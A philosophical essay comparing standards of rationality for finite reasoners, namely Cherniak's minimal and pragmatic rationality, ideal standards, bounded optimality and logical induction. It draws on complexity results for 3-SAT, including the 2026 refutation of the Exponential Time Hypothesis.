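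The results will also be matters of degree. At most 14 per cent of the students in the marriage study gave the right answer. Perhaps nearly all of them would have done so with a hint, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether that would make the inference feasible for those who missed it. Someone predicting the students' answers should assume that most will miss it, while someone criticising their reasoning has to decide whether they should have thought of the question without help.

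Hoek regards a sharp line between minimal rationality and irrationality as an advantage, and objects that theories based on the form of sentences leave the line arbitrary or vague. But drawing Hoek's line sharply requires knowing which questions a person has asked, and the archivist's case shows that it can be unclear when someone has asked a question. Cherniak instead treats his conditions as probabilistic, so the easier an inference is for a person, the more likely she is to make it. This fits results like those of the marriage study better than a sharp line would.

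Vagueness would be a serious defect if it let a theorist explain any behaviour after the event. If Smith's mistake is our only evidence that he keeps his beliefs about flames in separate compartments, then the compartments do not explain the mistake. But we could test the explanation by finding out which facts he recalls when he thinks about matches, and using this to predict his mistakes in other situations. Those predictions could turn out wrong even if we could not draw an exact line between the inferences he can make and those he cannot.

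## What complexity theory shows about the feasibility of logic

Only experiments can establish which inferences a particular person finds easy. But we might be able to show from mathematics and physics alone that some tasks are too large for any physical reasoner. Cherniak tried to do this with a calculation about checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent.

### The 138 propositions

W. V. Quine and Davidson held that an interpreter should treat people's beliefs as consistent, apart from confusions they would correct. Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), imagines an ideal computer that tests beliefs with a truth table, to show how much computation perfect consistency would require. The table covers only propositional logic and has one line for each of the 2ⁿ ways that *n* independent propositions can be true or false. The computer checks each line in the time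 light takes to cross a proton.

- A proton is about 10⁻¹³ centimetres across and light travels about 3 × 10¹⁰ centimetres a second, so the crossing takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds.
- The computer therefore checks about 3 × 10²³ lines a second.
- Cherniak takes the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
- Since the big bang, the computer could have checked about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines.
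- The table for 138 propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would be just over halfway through.

The figure in Cherniak's article gives the crossing time as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, which is nearly ten times too long. This seems to be a copying error, because the next line of the figure uses 2.9 × 10²³ steps a second, which is almost exactly right. The error hardly matters, since with the printed time the largest table the computer could finish would have 133 propositions instead of 137. With the correct rate and the current estimate of the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, it would have 136. Even a million such computers working together could handle only 20 more propositions.

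People have far more than 138 beliefs. In the same article, Cherniak estimates that a human mind contains about three million elements, including 100,000 items of general knowledge.

### Better methods than a truth table

The calculation applies only to the truth-table method, and another method could be faster. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining, that if it is raining the river is rising, that if the river is rising the dam is under strain, and so on through 138 propositions, the last of which she also believes to be false. The truth table for these beliefs has 2¹³⁸ lines, but she can find the contradiction in 137 steps by following the chain.

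Not all beliefs form a chain, so researchers look for methods that are fast for any set of beliefs. Most of their results concern 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every belief is a clause of at most three parts joined by "or", each a simple sentence or its denial.

A clause such as "*A* or *B* or *C*" reduces the number of cases a program must check. If *A* is true, *n* − 1 sentences remain to be settled. If *A* is false and *B* is true, *n* − 2 remain. If both are false, *C* must be true, and *n* − 3 remain. The program never has to consider the case where all three are false. Repeating this branching takes about 1.84ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ. In 1985, Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a better branching method that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

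The best proved rate for problems of practical size comes from an algorithm called PPSZ. It goes through the sentences in random order. If a small group of clauses forces a truth value on a sentence, the algorithm assigns that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Most attempts fail, so it makes many. A refined analysis from July 2026 put the rate at about 1.30703ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, which tracks the record.

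| Method | Rate | Steps for 138 propositions | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 2ⁿ | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 10²⁵ years |
| Simple branching | 1.84ⁿ | 3 × 10³⁶ | 10²⁰ years |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618ⁿ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 2 trillion years |
| PPSZ | 1.307ⁿ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4 months |

By the figures in the last row, an ordinary computer could handle Cherniak's example. The comparison is rough, because the rates leave out factors that grow more slowly and one step of PPSZ takes more work than one step of simple branching. PPSZ also relies on chance. If it finds truth values that make all the beliefs true, the beliefs are certainly consistent, but if it finds none, they are only very probably inconsistent.

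The restriction to three parts matters more. A longer belief can be split into three-part beliefs by adding new sentences. For example, "*A* or *B* or *C* or *D*" becomes "*A* or *B* or *Z*" and "not *Z* or *C* or *D*", where *Z* is new. A belief with seven parts needs four new sentences, so 55 such beliefs would raise the number of sentences from 138 to 358. With *n* at 358, 1.307ⁿ is larger than 2¹³⁸, so the truth table for the original 138 sentences is the better method. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that it is still open whether any method can replace the 2 in 2ⁿ by a smaller constant when clauses can be any length. Some sets of 138 long beliefs may therefore be almost as hard to test as Cherniak's calculation suggests, though nobody has proved it.

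### Worst cases and typical cases

The rates in the table are guarantees for the hardest inputs of each size. Engineers check circuit designs and software with programs called SAT solvers, which routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables (here, simple sentences), and sometimes millions, although no theorem guarantees that they will finish such formulas in reasonable time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists satisfiability among the problems that every known method takes exponential time to solve in the worst case, but that can be solved in polynomial time for many inputs of practical interest.

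Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses a truth value for one sentence and works out which other values this forces. When no other values follow, it guesses again. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination, so a single contradiction can eliminate very many lines of the truth table.

Working out forced values also gives a simpler solution to the marriage puzzle, in which unmarried Jack looks at Kate and Kate looks at married George. Suppose no unmarried person is looking at a married one. Jack is unmarried, so Kate can't be married. But then Kate is an unmarried person looking at George, who is married. This contradicts the supposition, so some unmarried person is looking at a married one, and we don't need to consider separate cases for whether Kate is married.

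Solvers fail on some inputs that people find trivial. Suppose that 12 guests each have a room to themselves in a hotel with 11 rooms. Describing this takes 132 simple sentences of the form "guest 5 is in room 8". Anyone who counts the guests and the rooms sees at once that the description is inconsistent. A standard solver instead draws its conclusions by resolution, the rule that goes from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A* or *C*" to "*B* or *C*". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps resolution needs to show the inconsistency grows exponentially with the number of guests.

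Random formulas can be hard too. When each clause has three parts, the hardest formulas have a little over four clauses per variable, about the ratio at which half of them are consistent. When such a formula is inconsistent, solvers can normally show this in less than a second if it has 138 variables, but they usually cannot show it if the formula has a thousand.

Hard cases count against an interpreter's assumption that people are perfectly consistent, even if such cases are rare, because the assumption requires people to detect the contradictions in every set of beliefs. But hard cases do not show that a particular woman could not have found a particular contradiction. Hers might be a chain of implications, which is easy to find even when other contradictions of the same size are hard to find. Nobody knows whether ordinary beliefs, taken together, are more like a circuit design or a random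 formula.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is some constant *c* above zero such that any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. PPSZ's rate of 1.307ⁿ is the same as 2^(0.386*n*). If the hypothesis is true, researchers could still lower the 0.386, but not below *c*.

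OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

for *n* variables and *m* clauses of any fixed maximum length. Here O(1) stands for some constant, and the other O allows a constant multiple of what is in the brackets. The algorithm also counts the combinations of truth values that make all the clauses true. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a second algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both refutations have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

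The exponent is still *n* times a multiplier, log log *n* / √log *n*, but the multiplier approaches zero as *n* grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It shrinks very slowly, however. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the multiplier would be 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It would fall below PPSZ's 0.386 for good only at about 2⁵⁵⁸ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

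The actual algorithms need even larger inputs before they do anything other than try every combination, as Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own choice of parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). The version in the main text tries every combination for any input with fewer than 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. A version in an appendix does the same for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Given Cherniak's 138 propositions, either version would try all 2¹³⁸ combinations.

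*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why Anthropic's algorithm has the same limitation. The algorithm turns the counting problem into a sum over a network in which every node is joined to every other, and then repeatedly merges groups of nodes. Each level of merging multiplies the exponent by a constant less than 1 but squares the number of nodes required. If the constant is 1/√2, ten levels reduce the exponent to 1/32 of its original size and raise the number of nodes required from 10 to 10¹⁰²⁴.

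Majdoddin improved the algorithm and estimated that, for 3-SAT in general, it would become faster than the best earlier methods at about 2 to the power 8.6 billion variables. Better constants would not bring this number down to a practical size, because Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could be faster than those methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, counting only the main term of the running time.

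The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice. The algorithms also offer no improvement for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

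A philosopher can therefore no longer argue that consistency is infeasible because testing it takes exponential time, as the hypothesis defined it. But most arguments about finite reasoners never relied on that claim. Cherniak's calculation is about truth tables, Church's theorem is proved, and the arguments that optimal choice is intractable assume only that P differs from NP or from a larger class. The hypothesis implied that P differs from NP, but refuting it leaves that question open. Brunner and colleagues also point out that an older and weaker conjecture survives. On that conjecture, testing clauses of total length *L* takes more than 2^(*L*^*c*) steps in the worst case, for any *c* below 1, such as 0.99.

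The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens one kind of support for these arguments. Researchers had used the hypothesis for more than 25 years to conclude that other problems were hard, and much of the evidence for it was that they had failed to find a faster algorithm. Part of the evidence that P differs from NP is also that researchers have failed to find fast algorithms.

### Polynomial time as a measure of feasibility

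The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main reasons for using polynomial time as the test of feasibility, a convention it calls the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. The first is that the class of polynomial-time problems hardly depends on the machine. A Turing machine moves along a tape one square at a time, while an ordinary computer can jump straight to any place in its memory. The Turing machine can still imitate the computer in at most roughly the cube of the number of steps, so a method that takes polynomial time on the computer also takes polynomial time on the Turing machine. The second reason is that, in practice, people have usually found polynomial-time methods for the problems they can solve reliably on all the inputs they care about, and usually haven't found them for other problems.

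The thesis applies less well to whether a reasoner can deal with one particular set of 138 propositions. The table compares five possible running times, two of them from the encyclopedia's list of caveats.

| Running time | Polynomial? | Steps when *n* = 138 |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | Yes | 2.6 million |
| *n*²⁰ | Yes | 6 × 10⁴² |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n* | Yes | 10³⁰³ |
| 2ⁿ | No | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 2^(*n*/1,000,000) | No | About 1 |

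A method that took *n*²⁰ steps would prove that P equals NP, but it would be slower than a truth table for 138 propositions. The new 3-SAT algorithms are a real example of a similar gap. They are much faster than exhaustive search in the limit, but OpenAI's algorithm is identical to exhaustive search on every input that any computer could store.

A more basic difficulty is that complexity theory classifies problems with infinitely many inputs. Goldbach's conjecture is a single question, so either a program that just prints "true" or one that just prints "false" answers it correctly in a single step, although nobody knows which. More generally, a program can answer any finite list of questions quickly by looking up the answers in a stored table. So the fact that a problem is NP-hard never implies by itself that a particular instance is hard. To show that an inference is beyond every physical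 reasoner, one needs a bound for inputs of a specific size.

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved such a bound for a logic whose sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. A circuit able to decide every sentence of up to 610 symbols would need at least 10¹²⁵ gates. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the known universe. Unlike Cherniak's calculation, this bound applies to every method, including looking up answers in a table, because a circuit can contain the table. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for propositional logic.

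Growth rates are still relevant to rationality. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy, and gives logical omniscience as one example. In Hintikka's logic, anyone who knows the rules of chess knows a best strategy, just as with tic-tac-toe. Artemov and Kuznets (2013), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, propose a quantitative test for theories of knowledge because earlier remedies for omniscience could not explain the difference between the two games.

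The growth rate also bears on whether a reasoner could keep meeting a standard as its beliefs accumulated. If testing n beliefs for consistency took 2ⁿ steps, a person who acquired ten more beliefs would need about a thousand times as long. This gives reason to doubt that any finite creature could stay consistent throughout its life, but it doesn't determine whether the man below the dam could have found one contradiction this morning.

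### Heuristics

If P differs from NP, any method that always finishes in polynomial time must give a wrong answer, or no answer, to some questions about consistency. Cherniak accepts this and argues that the mind must use "quick-and-dirty" procedures, which are tractable but formally incorrect or incomplete. For example, a person might follow forced consequences until there are no more, and never guess. Her method is incomplete because it misses contradictions like the one about the hotel. If she judges a general claim by a typical example, her method is incorrect because it will sometimes accept a false claim.

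Cherniak holds that such mistakes do not show that a person is irrational. A method that was always right could leave her unable to act while she worked through a hard case, whereas a heuristic gives her an answer that is better than a guess in time to act on it.

Psychologists also use heuristics to explain how people perform intractable tasks. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) argues that this makes no sense, because a heuristic cannot explain how people work out the right answers if it gives different ones. Suppose a psychologist claims that people can tell whether beliefs are consistent, learns that the problem is NP-hard, and adds that people do it with a heuristic. On the hotel problem, the original claim predicts the answer "inconsistent", but the heuristic predicts "consistent". If subjects say "consistent",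 their answer supports the claim that they use the heuristic but refutes the claim that they can tell whether beliefs are consistent.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider several ways to rescue the explanation, all on the assumption that P differs from NP:

- The heuristic might make only a few mistakes. But if the number of mistakes were finite, a programmer could list the right answers in a table and have the program check the table first. The result would be an exact polynomial-time method, which cannot exist. Every polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem therefore fails on infinitely many inputs.
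- Its answers might always be close to the right ones. Suppose that, for any consistent set of 138 propositions, a heuristic always gave truth values that differed in at most three places from a combination that makes all the beliefs true. There are only 438,128 combinations that close to its answer, so a computer could check them all. The number grows only as fast as *n*³, so this too would give an exact method in polynomial time.
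- A person might have several heuristics, at least one of which is right in each case. She would still need to know which one to trust, and no polynomial-time procedure can always tell her.
- The heuristic might be right in all the cases that matter. Then the theorist should say which cases those are and prove that they are tractable. The theory would no longer claim that people solve the intractable problem.

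These results support Cherniak's defence more than they threaten it. He does not say that heuristics give people perfect logical ability, and the first result implies that no amount of ingenuity would remove the mistakes. Van Rooij and colleagues praise him for changing the account of what people can do instead of inventing a method for doing the impossible. But they criticise him for suggesting, without proof, that a weaker ability is tractable. They argue that even being right more often than a random guess is as intractable as being right every time.

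Whether they are correct depends on what "more often" means. Suppose a program picks one combination of truth values at random and answers "consistent" if it makes all the beliefs true. If it does not, the program answers "consistent" with a probability very slightly below one half, and "inconsistent" the rest of the time. This program is quick, and with a suitable choice of that probability it is right more than half the time on every input. But its advantage over guessing may be less than 10⁻⁴¹ for 138 propositions, which is too small to be useful.

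The claim of intractability holds if the advantage has to be noticeable. If a program were right 51 per cent of the time on every input, the majority answer from 70,000 runs would be wrong less than once in a million. A fast program like this would solve satisfiability almost perfectly, which theorists think is impossible. But Cherniak only needs a heuristic that beats guessing on most of the problems a person meets, even if it is hopeless on the rest, and a theorem about worst cases does not rule that out.

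Lowering the standard to "good enough" has similarly mixed results, because the task can be easy or intractable depending on where the reasoner sets her aspiration level. Suppose she has 800 beliefs, each made of exactly three parts about different sentences, joined by "or", and wants to find truth values that make as many of the beliefs true as possible. A quick method can always make at least 700 of them true, or seven eighths. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 90 per cent, even when all the beliefs could be true together.

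Perfect accuracy can still be feasible when the inputs are restricted. If no clause has more than two parts, a polynomial-time method can correctly test any number of clauses for consistency. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore recommend that theorists restrict the inputs as well as lower the standard, and prove that the result is tractable.

Cherniak's account of memory suggests one such restriction. He applies his stricter standard only to beliefs that are active together, and active memory holds about six items. If these are six simple sentences, even a complete truth table has only 64 lines.

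## What each standard condemns in a finite reasoner

The same mistake can violate one standard of rationality and not another. Three cases bring out most of the differences:

- A man who lives below a dam believes that it is raining and that rain will break the dam, but he does not conclude that the dam will break.
- A mathematician in 1981 accepts the axioms of arithmetic and longs to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from them, but she cannot find out.
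- A program prints a new theorem every day, forever. It prints the *n*th theorem quickly, but a proof of that theorem appears only on day *n*². By day 10,000, a reasoner has seen 10,000 theorems and proofs of the first 100. It still prices every theorem that lacks a proof at 50 cents, and it never stops doing so.

| Standard | The dam | Goldbach's conjecture | The list of theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
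| Minimal rationality | He has beliefs, unless he always misses such conclusions | She has beliefs | It has beliefs, if it meets the condition elsewhere |
| Pragmatic rationality | Violation | No violation, if the inference was infeasible | No violation |
| Ideal standard | Violation | Violation | Violation from the first day |
| Bounded optimality | Violation if another program would have done better overall | Depends on which programs count | Depends on what is at stake |
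| Logical induction | No violation, unless such lapses never stop | No violation | Violation |

Cherniak himself says that the man would have no beliefs if he never drew such conclusions, and that the mathematician does believe the axioms. The other verdicts follow from the definitions. Most comparisons between Cherniak and logical induction also follow from the definitions, because the work on logical induction does not build on his. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Hintikka, Simon and Aaronson but not Cherniak, and their abridged version does not cite him either. Russell and Subramanian cite Cherniak's 1986 book and note that it sets lower rather than upper bounds on a rational agent's reasoning powers.

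### The dam

Under pragmatic rationality, the man is at fault because he could have drawn the conclusion and it might have saved him. Defenders of the ideal also fault him, but they would fault him in the same way for failing to infer "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining."

Under bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian judge an agent first by its actions, whether or not any thinking lies behind them. A man who lives below a dam and runs uphill from habit whenever he hears rain may never think about the dam, yet his program could be the best one for someone living there.

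To apply logical induction, we have to give the man prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework also works outside mathematics, because the deductive process could publish observations, such as the contents of a webcam image. Those observations could include the weather. Suppose one morning the man prices "it is raining" at 95 cents, "if it is raining, the dam will break" at 95 cents, and "the dam will break" at 10 cents. A trader sells him one share in each of the first two sentences and buys one share in the third, which leaves the trader with $1.80 in cash.

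| World | Trader owes | Trader's share is worth | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raining, dam breaks | $2 | $1 | $0.80 |
| Raining, dam holds | $1 | $0 | $0.80 |
| Dry, dam breaks | $1 | $1 | $1.80 |
| Dry, dam holds | $1 | $0 | $0.80 |

The trader makes at least 80 cents whatever happens, so the man's prices are open to a Dutch book. But he violates the logical induction criterion only if he sets such prices on infinitely many mornings. Suppose one reasoner makes this mistake on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, while another makes it every day for a million days and then never again. The first violates the criterion, even though it makes only four such mistakes in its first 30 years, while the second may satisfy it.

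### Goldbach's conjecture

Pragmatic rationality excuses the mathematician if she could not feasibly have settled the conjecture. Suppose somebody later finds a ten-page proof that she could easily have followed. She could have written out every step in 1981, but she had no way of finding the proof. Cherniak divides the ability to make inferences into choosing them and completing them. This suggests that an inference is feasible for her only if she can find it, and that the existence of a short proof made of easy steps is not enough to make the conjecture feasible to settle.

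The reasoner falls short of the ideal standard because the second-order axioms Cherniak has in mind settle the question one way or the other. Smithies would add that we cannot fairly blame her.

Bounded optimality condemns a mathematician for not knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, if knowing the answer would make her life go better. Russell and Subramanian call a way of behaving feasible for a machine if some program running on that machine produces it, with each output arriving at the right time. A program could store the answer to the conjecture and print it when asked, so giving the right answer is feasible in this sense. The best program for her brain would therefore have the answer built in, and she is running a worse one.

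Averaging over many possible environments does not help, because the conjecture has the same truth value in all of them. To excuse her, we have to exclude programs that nobody could have written or learned without already knowing the answer. We then have to say what a person could have learned by 1981, which is close to the question Cherniak faces about which inferences are feasible.

Under logical induction, she could have given the conjecture any price at all in 1981. The criterion restricts only where the price ends up.

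### The list of theorems

The reasoner with the list has seen 100 theorems out of 100 turn out to be provable, and still gives even odds on the rest. Neither of Cherniak's standards condemns this, though most people would call it unreasonable. The reasoner cannot prove the 10,000th theorem in time, so that inference is infeasible. It could guess from the first 100 that the rest are true too, but this is induction, and the evidence does not entail the conclusion. Cherniak expressly sets aside whether believers need any inductive ability. His norm requires "all (and only)" the feasible and useful sound inferences, and if we applied it outside deduction, the word "only" would even forbid the guess.

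Defenders of the ideal find too much fault. They require certainty about every theorem from the first day, so a reasoner that had learned to assign new theorems a probability of 0.99 would also fall short, though by less.

Under bounded optimality, the verdict depends on the environment. If nothing the agent cares about depends on the list, a program that ignores it does at least as well as any other. If the agent has to bet on the list every day and no other list appears, the best program accepts every theorem without waiting for evidence. A program that first checks whether a list is reliable is better only if the environment also contains unreliable lists.

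Logical induction is the only one of the five standards that this reasoner violates by failing to learn. A trader can buy one share in the *n*th theorem the day before its proof appears, collect $1 the next day, and wait for the next proof. By day 10,000 the trader has made about $50 and has never had more than 50 cents at risk, and its gains grow without limit. This verdict holds only if the reasoner never changes. If the reasoner learned on day 10,001, or even on day ten billion, this trader would not exploit it.

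### Limited reasoners and limited critics

Cherniak and the theory of logical induction both use computational limits to avoid requiring omniscience. Cherniak applies them to the reasoner, excusing it from inferences that are too hard for it. The logical induction criterion applies them to the traders. The reasoner can use any amount of computation as long as it finishes each day's prices, and to satisfy the criterion it has to do more computation than any one trader.

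Cherniak contrasts people, whose limits are fixed, with Turing machines, whose memory and computing time are potentially infinite. The reasoner in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe has "more and more computing power each day", so it is not in the finitary predicament.

The growth in computing power is necessary. Suppose a machine does at most a million steps of work a day, including any proofs it checks. By day *n* it has done at most a million times *n* steps, so a polynomial-time trader can repeat all its work and calculate its next prices in advance. The trader can then exploit the machine with sentences that refer to their own prices. So no machine whose daily capacity is fixed, or grows only polynomially, can be a logical inductor, at least if the deductive process can prove facts about programs.

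This matters for the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Cherniak accepts within limits. Suppose a person's prices show a pattern of mistakes that a trader finds in *n*³ steps. On day 10,000 of her life, when she is about 27, the trader may use a trillion steps. She cannot do that many in her head, so the trader's success does not show that she could have noticed the pattern. A fairer test would use only traders that do less work than she can. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for weaker traders, but they do not say which class would suit a human.

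### Goals

Cherniak's requirements depend on what the reasoner wants. The man has to think about the dam because he wants to live. If he lived on a hill and cared about nobody in the valley, he would have no reason to think about it. Under logical induction, a share in any true sentence is worth $1, whether it is about the dam or about penguins.

The two standards can therefore rank reasoners in opposite ways. Suppose one reasoner thinks well all his life except once, when he fails to work out that a dam will break. Another never makes a mistake that affects its survival, but forever gives too little probability to an endless list of number theorems that nobody will ever use. The first violates pragmatic rationality but not the logical induction criterion, and the second does the opposite.

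Garrabrant and colleagues recognise that their theory leaves goals out. They list 17 features they would like a reasoner to have. One of these, which they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage, is the ability to direct its effort to the claims that matter for a decision. For example, one might want a reasoner to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, but they say there is "no obvious mechanism for steering" their algorithm towards it. They suggest that a separate decision-making program might consult a logical inductor about which mathematical facts are related to the conjecture, but call this speculative.

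One advantage of leaving out goals is that logical induction can condemn someone who is convinced that thinking is useless. Pragmatic rationality does not condemn him, because no inference seems useful to him. But if he never corrected his prices, traders could profit from him whatever he thought about the value of thinking.

### A reasoner that is absurd for a million days

Cherniak's requirements apply at a particular time, while the logical induction criterion contains no deadline. Under Cherniak's requirements, if the man has an hour before the water arrives, he ought to draw his conclusion within the hour.

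A reasoner could price every sentence at zero for its first million days, or about 2,700 years, and then match a known logical inductor's prices every day after that. A trader that bought one share a day in "either it is raining or it is not" would make $1 million in those first million days. But the reasoner's prices differ from a logical inductor's on only finitely many days, so by the theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues it still satisfies the logical induction criterion.

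Cherniak would say that the reasoner had no beliefs for those 2,700 years, because its prices could not guide any action. It went wrong every day by the ideal standard. It also went wrong by the standard of bounded optimality if results in the first million days count towards the total, but not if the designer cares only about the average result over an infinite future.

The same construction works for any finite record. If we take every price that a person implicitly gave in 80 years, however foolish, and continue the sequence with the prices of a logical inductor, the whole sequence satisfies the criterion. So nothing she did in her lifetime violated it. A good record wouldn't prove that she satisfied it either, because we can continue the sequence with nonsense forever. We can therefore apply the criterion to a program whose entire future we can reason about, but not to a person's lifetime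 of prices.

The published algorithm can behave in the same way as the reasoner in this example. Its list of traders can be in any order, and trader *k* joins only on day *k*. If the first million traders on the list never trade, the combined trading firm places no orders for a million days. It cannot gain at any prices during that time, so the algorithm may set them all to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a logical inductor "may occasionally jump to unwarranted conclusions", such as complete certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. They reply that it always corrects these errors eventually.

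### Why exploitability should matter

The original Dutch book argument was unfair to the reasoner, because a bookmaker could win simply by knowing a theorem that the reasoner did not. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, called for weaker versions of the argument, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe this idea as the cornerstone of their framework. Limiting the bookmaker removes the unfairness, but it does not yet explain why losing to a limited bookmaker would be a fault.

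One explanation treats the trader's profit as evidence of a flaw in the reasoner. If a trader can profit forever, the reasoner's mistakes follow a pattern simple enough for a polynomial-time program to use. A reasoner with more computing power than the trader could have run the same program and corrected its own prices. Its losses show that it failed to do something it could have done, which is a recognisable kind of irrationality even if nobody ever makes a bet. This argument is convincing for a reasoner whose capacity keeps growing, but it doesn't apply to the person who would need a trillion steps.

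Cryptography offers a reason to excuse the remaining flaws. A cipher may stretch a 128-bit key into a million-bit stream. Only 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences can occur, so the stream is very far from random, and a test with unlimited time could recognise it by trying every key. But if no feasible test can tell the difference, people who use the cipher lose nothing by treating the stream as random. Similarly, a woman who assigns a probability of one in ten to each distant digit of pi being a 7 is wrong about every one of them, since each digit either is a 7 or isn't. But if no feasible method can pick out the digits for which her probability is too low, neither she nor anyone else can improve on her probabilities.

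The comparison with ciphers supports leniency towards flaws that nobody can find, but it gives less support to the claim that every flaw a trader can find is serious. Ciphers have real attackers, who look for the weakest point and use it as often as they can. The man below the dam has no opponent looking for the sentences he has mispriced, and the one mistake that drowns him is worth only 80 cents to a trader. Some violations could never lose the reasoner money. If a reasoner's price for an undecidable sentence falls to zero, a trader exploits it by holding shares that never pay out. If that price is wrong, it must be for some reason other than lost money.

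Cryptographers also want to know how safe a cipher is with a particular key length. They look for bounds on how likely an attacker is to succeed in a given number of steps, because a proof that attacks fail once keys are long enough does not show whether 128 digits are enough. The logical induction criterion has no comparable bounds, so a reasoner can satisfy it despite having a flaw that a simple test could find today, as long as the flaw eventually goes away.

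Garrabrant and colleagues offer another defence, which depends less on betting. They designed their criterion to secure only two of their 17 features, that a program can compute the probabilities and that nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten more turned out to follow, including calibration, which means roughly that, in the long run, about 30 per cent of the claims priced near 30 cents are true. On this view, the traders are a mathematical device, and we should accept the criterion because so many signs of good reasoning follow from it. This is a strong reason to think the criterion captures something important. But the ten features also hold only eventually or in the limit, so the defence doesn't help anyone evaluate a reasoner after a finite time.

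"Logical Induction" also suggests using logical inductors in place of logically omniscient reasoners in theoretical models, for example in economics. In that role, a logical inductor would be closer to a simplified model, like the ideal gas, than to a standard that a person could violate on a given day.

### Limits on finite losses

A stricter standard could limit how much a trader may gain by a given day, but it could not forbid all gains, because some polynomial-time trader has the right answers stored in its program. Suppose a reasoner has had no time to compute 1,000 digits of pi, and for each one it prices the claim that the digit is a 7 at 10 cents. A trader with those digits stored can buy the true claims, of which there are about 100, and sell the roughly 900 false ones, making about $180. The reasoner has done nothing wrong, and it would lose to a trader like this whatever its method.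 The trader would run out of stored answers on an endless list of digits, so a criterion about unlimited gains can ignore it. A finite standard has to allow larger gains to traders with more information stored in their programs.

The published algorithm already has a limit of this kind, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not state it as a standard. It follows from two numbers in their proof. The trading firm never gains more than $1, and the other traders never cost it more than $2. Trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars contributes its gains to the firm multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so after it joins it can never gain more than

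3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars

For trader 10 with a $5 budget, the limit is $98,304. For trader 100 with a $1 budget, it is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars, enough to allow a loss of $1 a day for more than 10²⁸ years. The losses before convergence may therefore be enormous, even though they are limited.

Different weights would give lower limits. If the list is in order of program length, a trader whose program has 20 binary digits is about the millionth on it, and its limit is more than 2 to the power of a million. The proof only requires the weights to have a finite total. With a suitable way of writing programs, the algorithm could therefore halve a trader's weight for each extra digit in its program instead of for each place on the list. The same trader with a $1 budget would then have a limit of about $6 million.

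A short list of traders brings the limit down much further. Suppose we choose 100 traders, allow each to lose at most $10, and give each a weight of one hundredth. If the reasoner sets prices from which the combined firm never gains more than $1, then no trader on the list can gain more than $1,090, because the other 99 can cost the firm at most $9.90, and 100 × ($1 + $9.90) = $1,090. If we adopt this figure as a standard, a finite record can violate it. For example, if one trader on the list buys one share a day in "1 + 1 = 2", a reasoner that prices the sentence at zero after its proof has appeared will break the limit in about three years.

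Garrabrant and colleagues propose an experiment along these lines, though without a loss limit. They would choose a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, and use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet tested whether such a program would learn logical patterns well in practice.

A finite version can also take goals into account. Whoever draws up the list could include traders that bet on dams and leave out those that bet on useless theorems. They could also make a share in "the dam will break" worth $1,000 instead of $1. The man's prices would then lose him $800 in one morning. If the limit were low enough, that morning's loss alone would violate the standard, just as what happens that morning violates pragmatic rationality.

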